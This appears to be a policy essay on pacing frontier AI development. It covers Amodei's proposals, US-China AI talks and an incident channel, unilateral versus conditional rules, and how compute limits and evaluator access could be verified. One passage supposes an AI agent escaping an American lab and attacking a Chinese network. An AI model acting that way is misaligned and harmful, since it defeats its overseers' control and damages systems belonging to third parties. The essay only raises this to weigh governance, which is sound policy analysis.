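The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Labs would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly.

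Graylin and Rosenwasser think Amodei's essay ends the argument that labs could not slow down because of China, but Amodei still worries about China. He thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He does not claim that China has already reciprocated, but he thinks America has time for tests if export controls keep China behind.

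In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He defined pacing as giving companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not as halting training. Under his proposal, Anthropic would admit evaluators unilaterally, companies in democracies would agree on limits with government support, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

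Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote only "Dario is right". Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Neither reply set out a policy on China, so their agreement did not settle what the labs would do if Chinese labs refused to join.

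President Trump answered the next day that America was ahead of China and should stay there. AsiaOne reports that he later denied playing down the risks and said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot". The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic was still preparing to go public, although OpenAI had put off its share sale for the year.

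*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the appeal as an attempt to keep market dominance, and noted that the same companies were still adding compute and releasing models. The accusation serves Beijing's interests, but it shows one difficulty with asking China to reciprocate. Chinese officials may see an American proposal for a common limit as a way to preserve the American lead, and Amodei's support for export controls gives them some reason to see it that way.

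### What Trump and Xi agreed

US and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but made no joint commitments. At talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China Daily called the exchanges candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

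At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both in a bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

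A channel like this could help in an emergency. If an AI agent escaped an American lab and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could explain that it was an accident. But the agreement does not limit what either country may train or release.

American officials have since emphasised its limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The accord that Trump and six American companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On 2 October, The Star reported that Trump had turned down further cooperation with China despite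 the progress at the summit (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

China was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November the dialogue had started. Neither government appears to have announced a common test or a limit on training since then.

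### Acting alone or only if China does

A rule can bind American labs whatever China does (a unilateral rule) or only while China accepts something similar (a conditional rule). The difference matters a great deal for a pause, but little for a duty to publish a safety framework, which takes the labs a few days.

In an older interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months, or a quarter, of its lead on safety, but he saw no good options if the two countries were level. A quarter of a four-to-nine-month lead would be only about one to two months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wanted Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls,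 and he praised the new incident channel.

Even people who doubt the race argument may oppose America stopping alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead and does not explain how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. Many advocates of a pause also want a mutual one. The campaign group PauseAI, which Alexander quotes, asks mainly for a treaty that includes China.

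Congress could write the condition into a law in several ways:

- It could delay the rule until China adopts an equivalent one. This protects the lead, but it lets Beijing postpone American safety rules by doing nothing.
- It could start the rule at once and suspend it if a Chinese model came within, for example, two months of the best American one. Someone would have to measure the gap, and estimates for the same model can differ by several months.
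- It could apply testing rules unconditionally and make only limits on training depend on China.

The last approach fits the evidence best, because testing would shorten the US lead only slightly, while a long halt could erase it. A unilateral testing rule has some value even if China does nothing. American labs will probably be the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, so requiring them to contain it could give governments and companies a few months to prepare before a Chinese model has the same ability.

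### What it would take to check compliance

How hard an agreement is to check depends on what it limits. If a lab publishes its weights, a requirement to test models before release is the easiest to check. American officials already download and test Chinese models, so they could find out whether a newly released one gives dangerous help. But they would find out only after the release, and could not recall the copies.

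Enforcing a limit on large training runs would require knowing where the chips are. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might reach 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would use about 100,000 chips for three months and draw roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling. Inspectors could look for a data centre of that size in satellite images and electricity records. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 3,000 chips for the same period, and a lab could hide that many much more easily.

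Inspectors would also need a reliable count of China's chips, and no such count exists. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled computing power is alone enough for 13 simultaneous runs of the larger size. Location technology on American chips would help, but it would not cover Huawei's, so China would have to accept something similar for its own chips.

A limit on using AI to speed up AI research would be the hardest to check. A lab could do this inside an existing data centre without starting a large training run, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the labs with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. American labs may accept METR on those terms. Beijing would have to let foreigners, or Chinese evaluators whom Washington trusted, into companies whose leading staff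 it bars from travelling freely. Washington would have to accept comparable inspections of labs whose secrets it is trying to keep from China.
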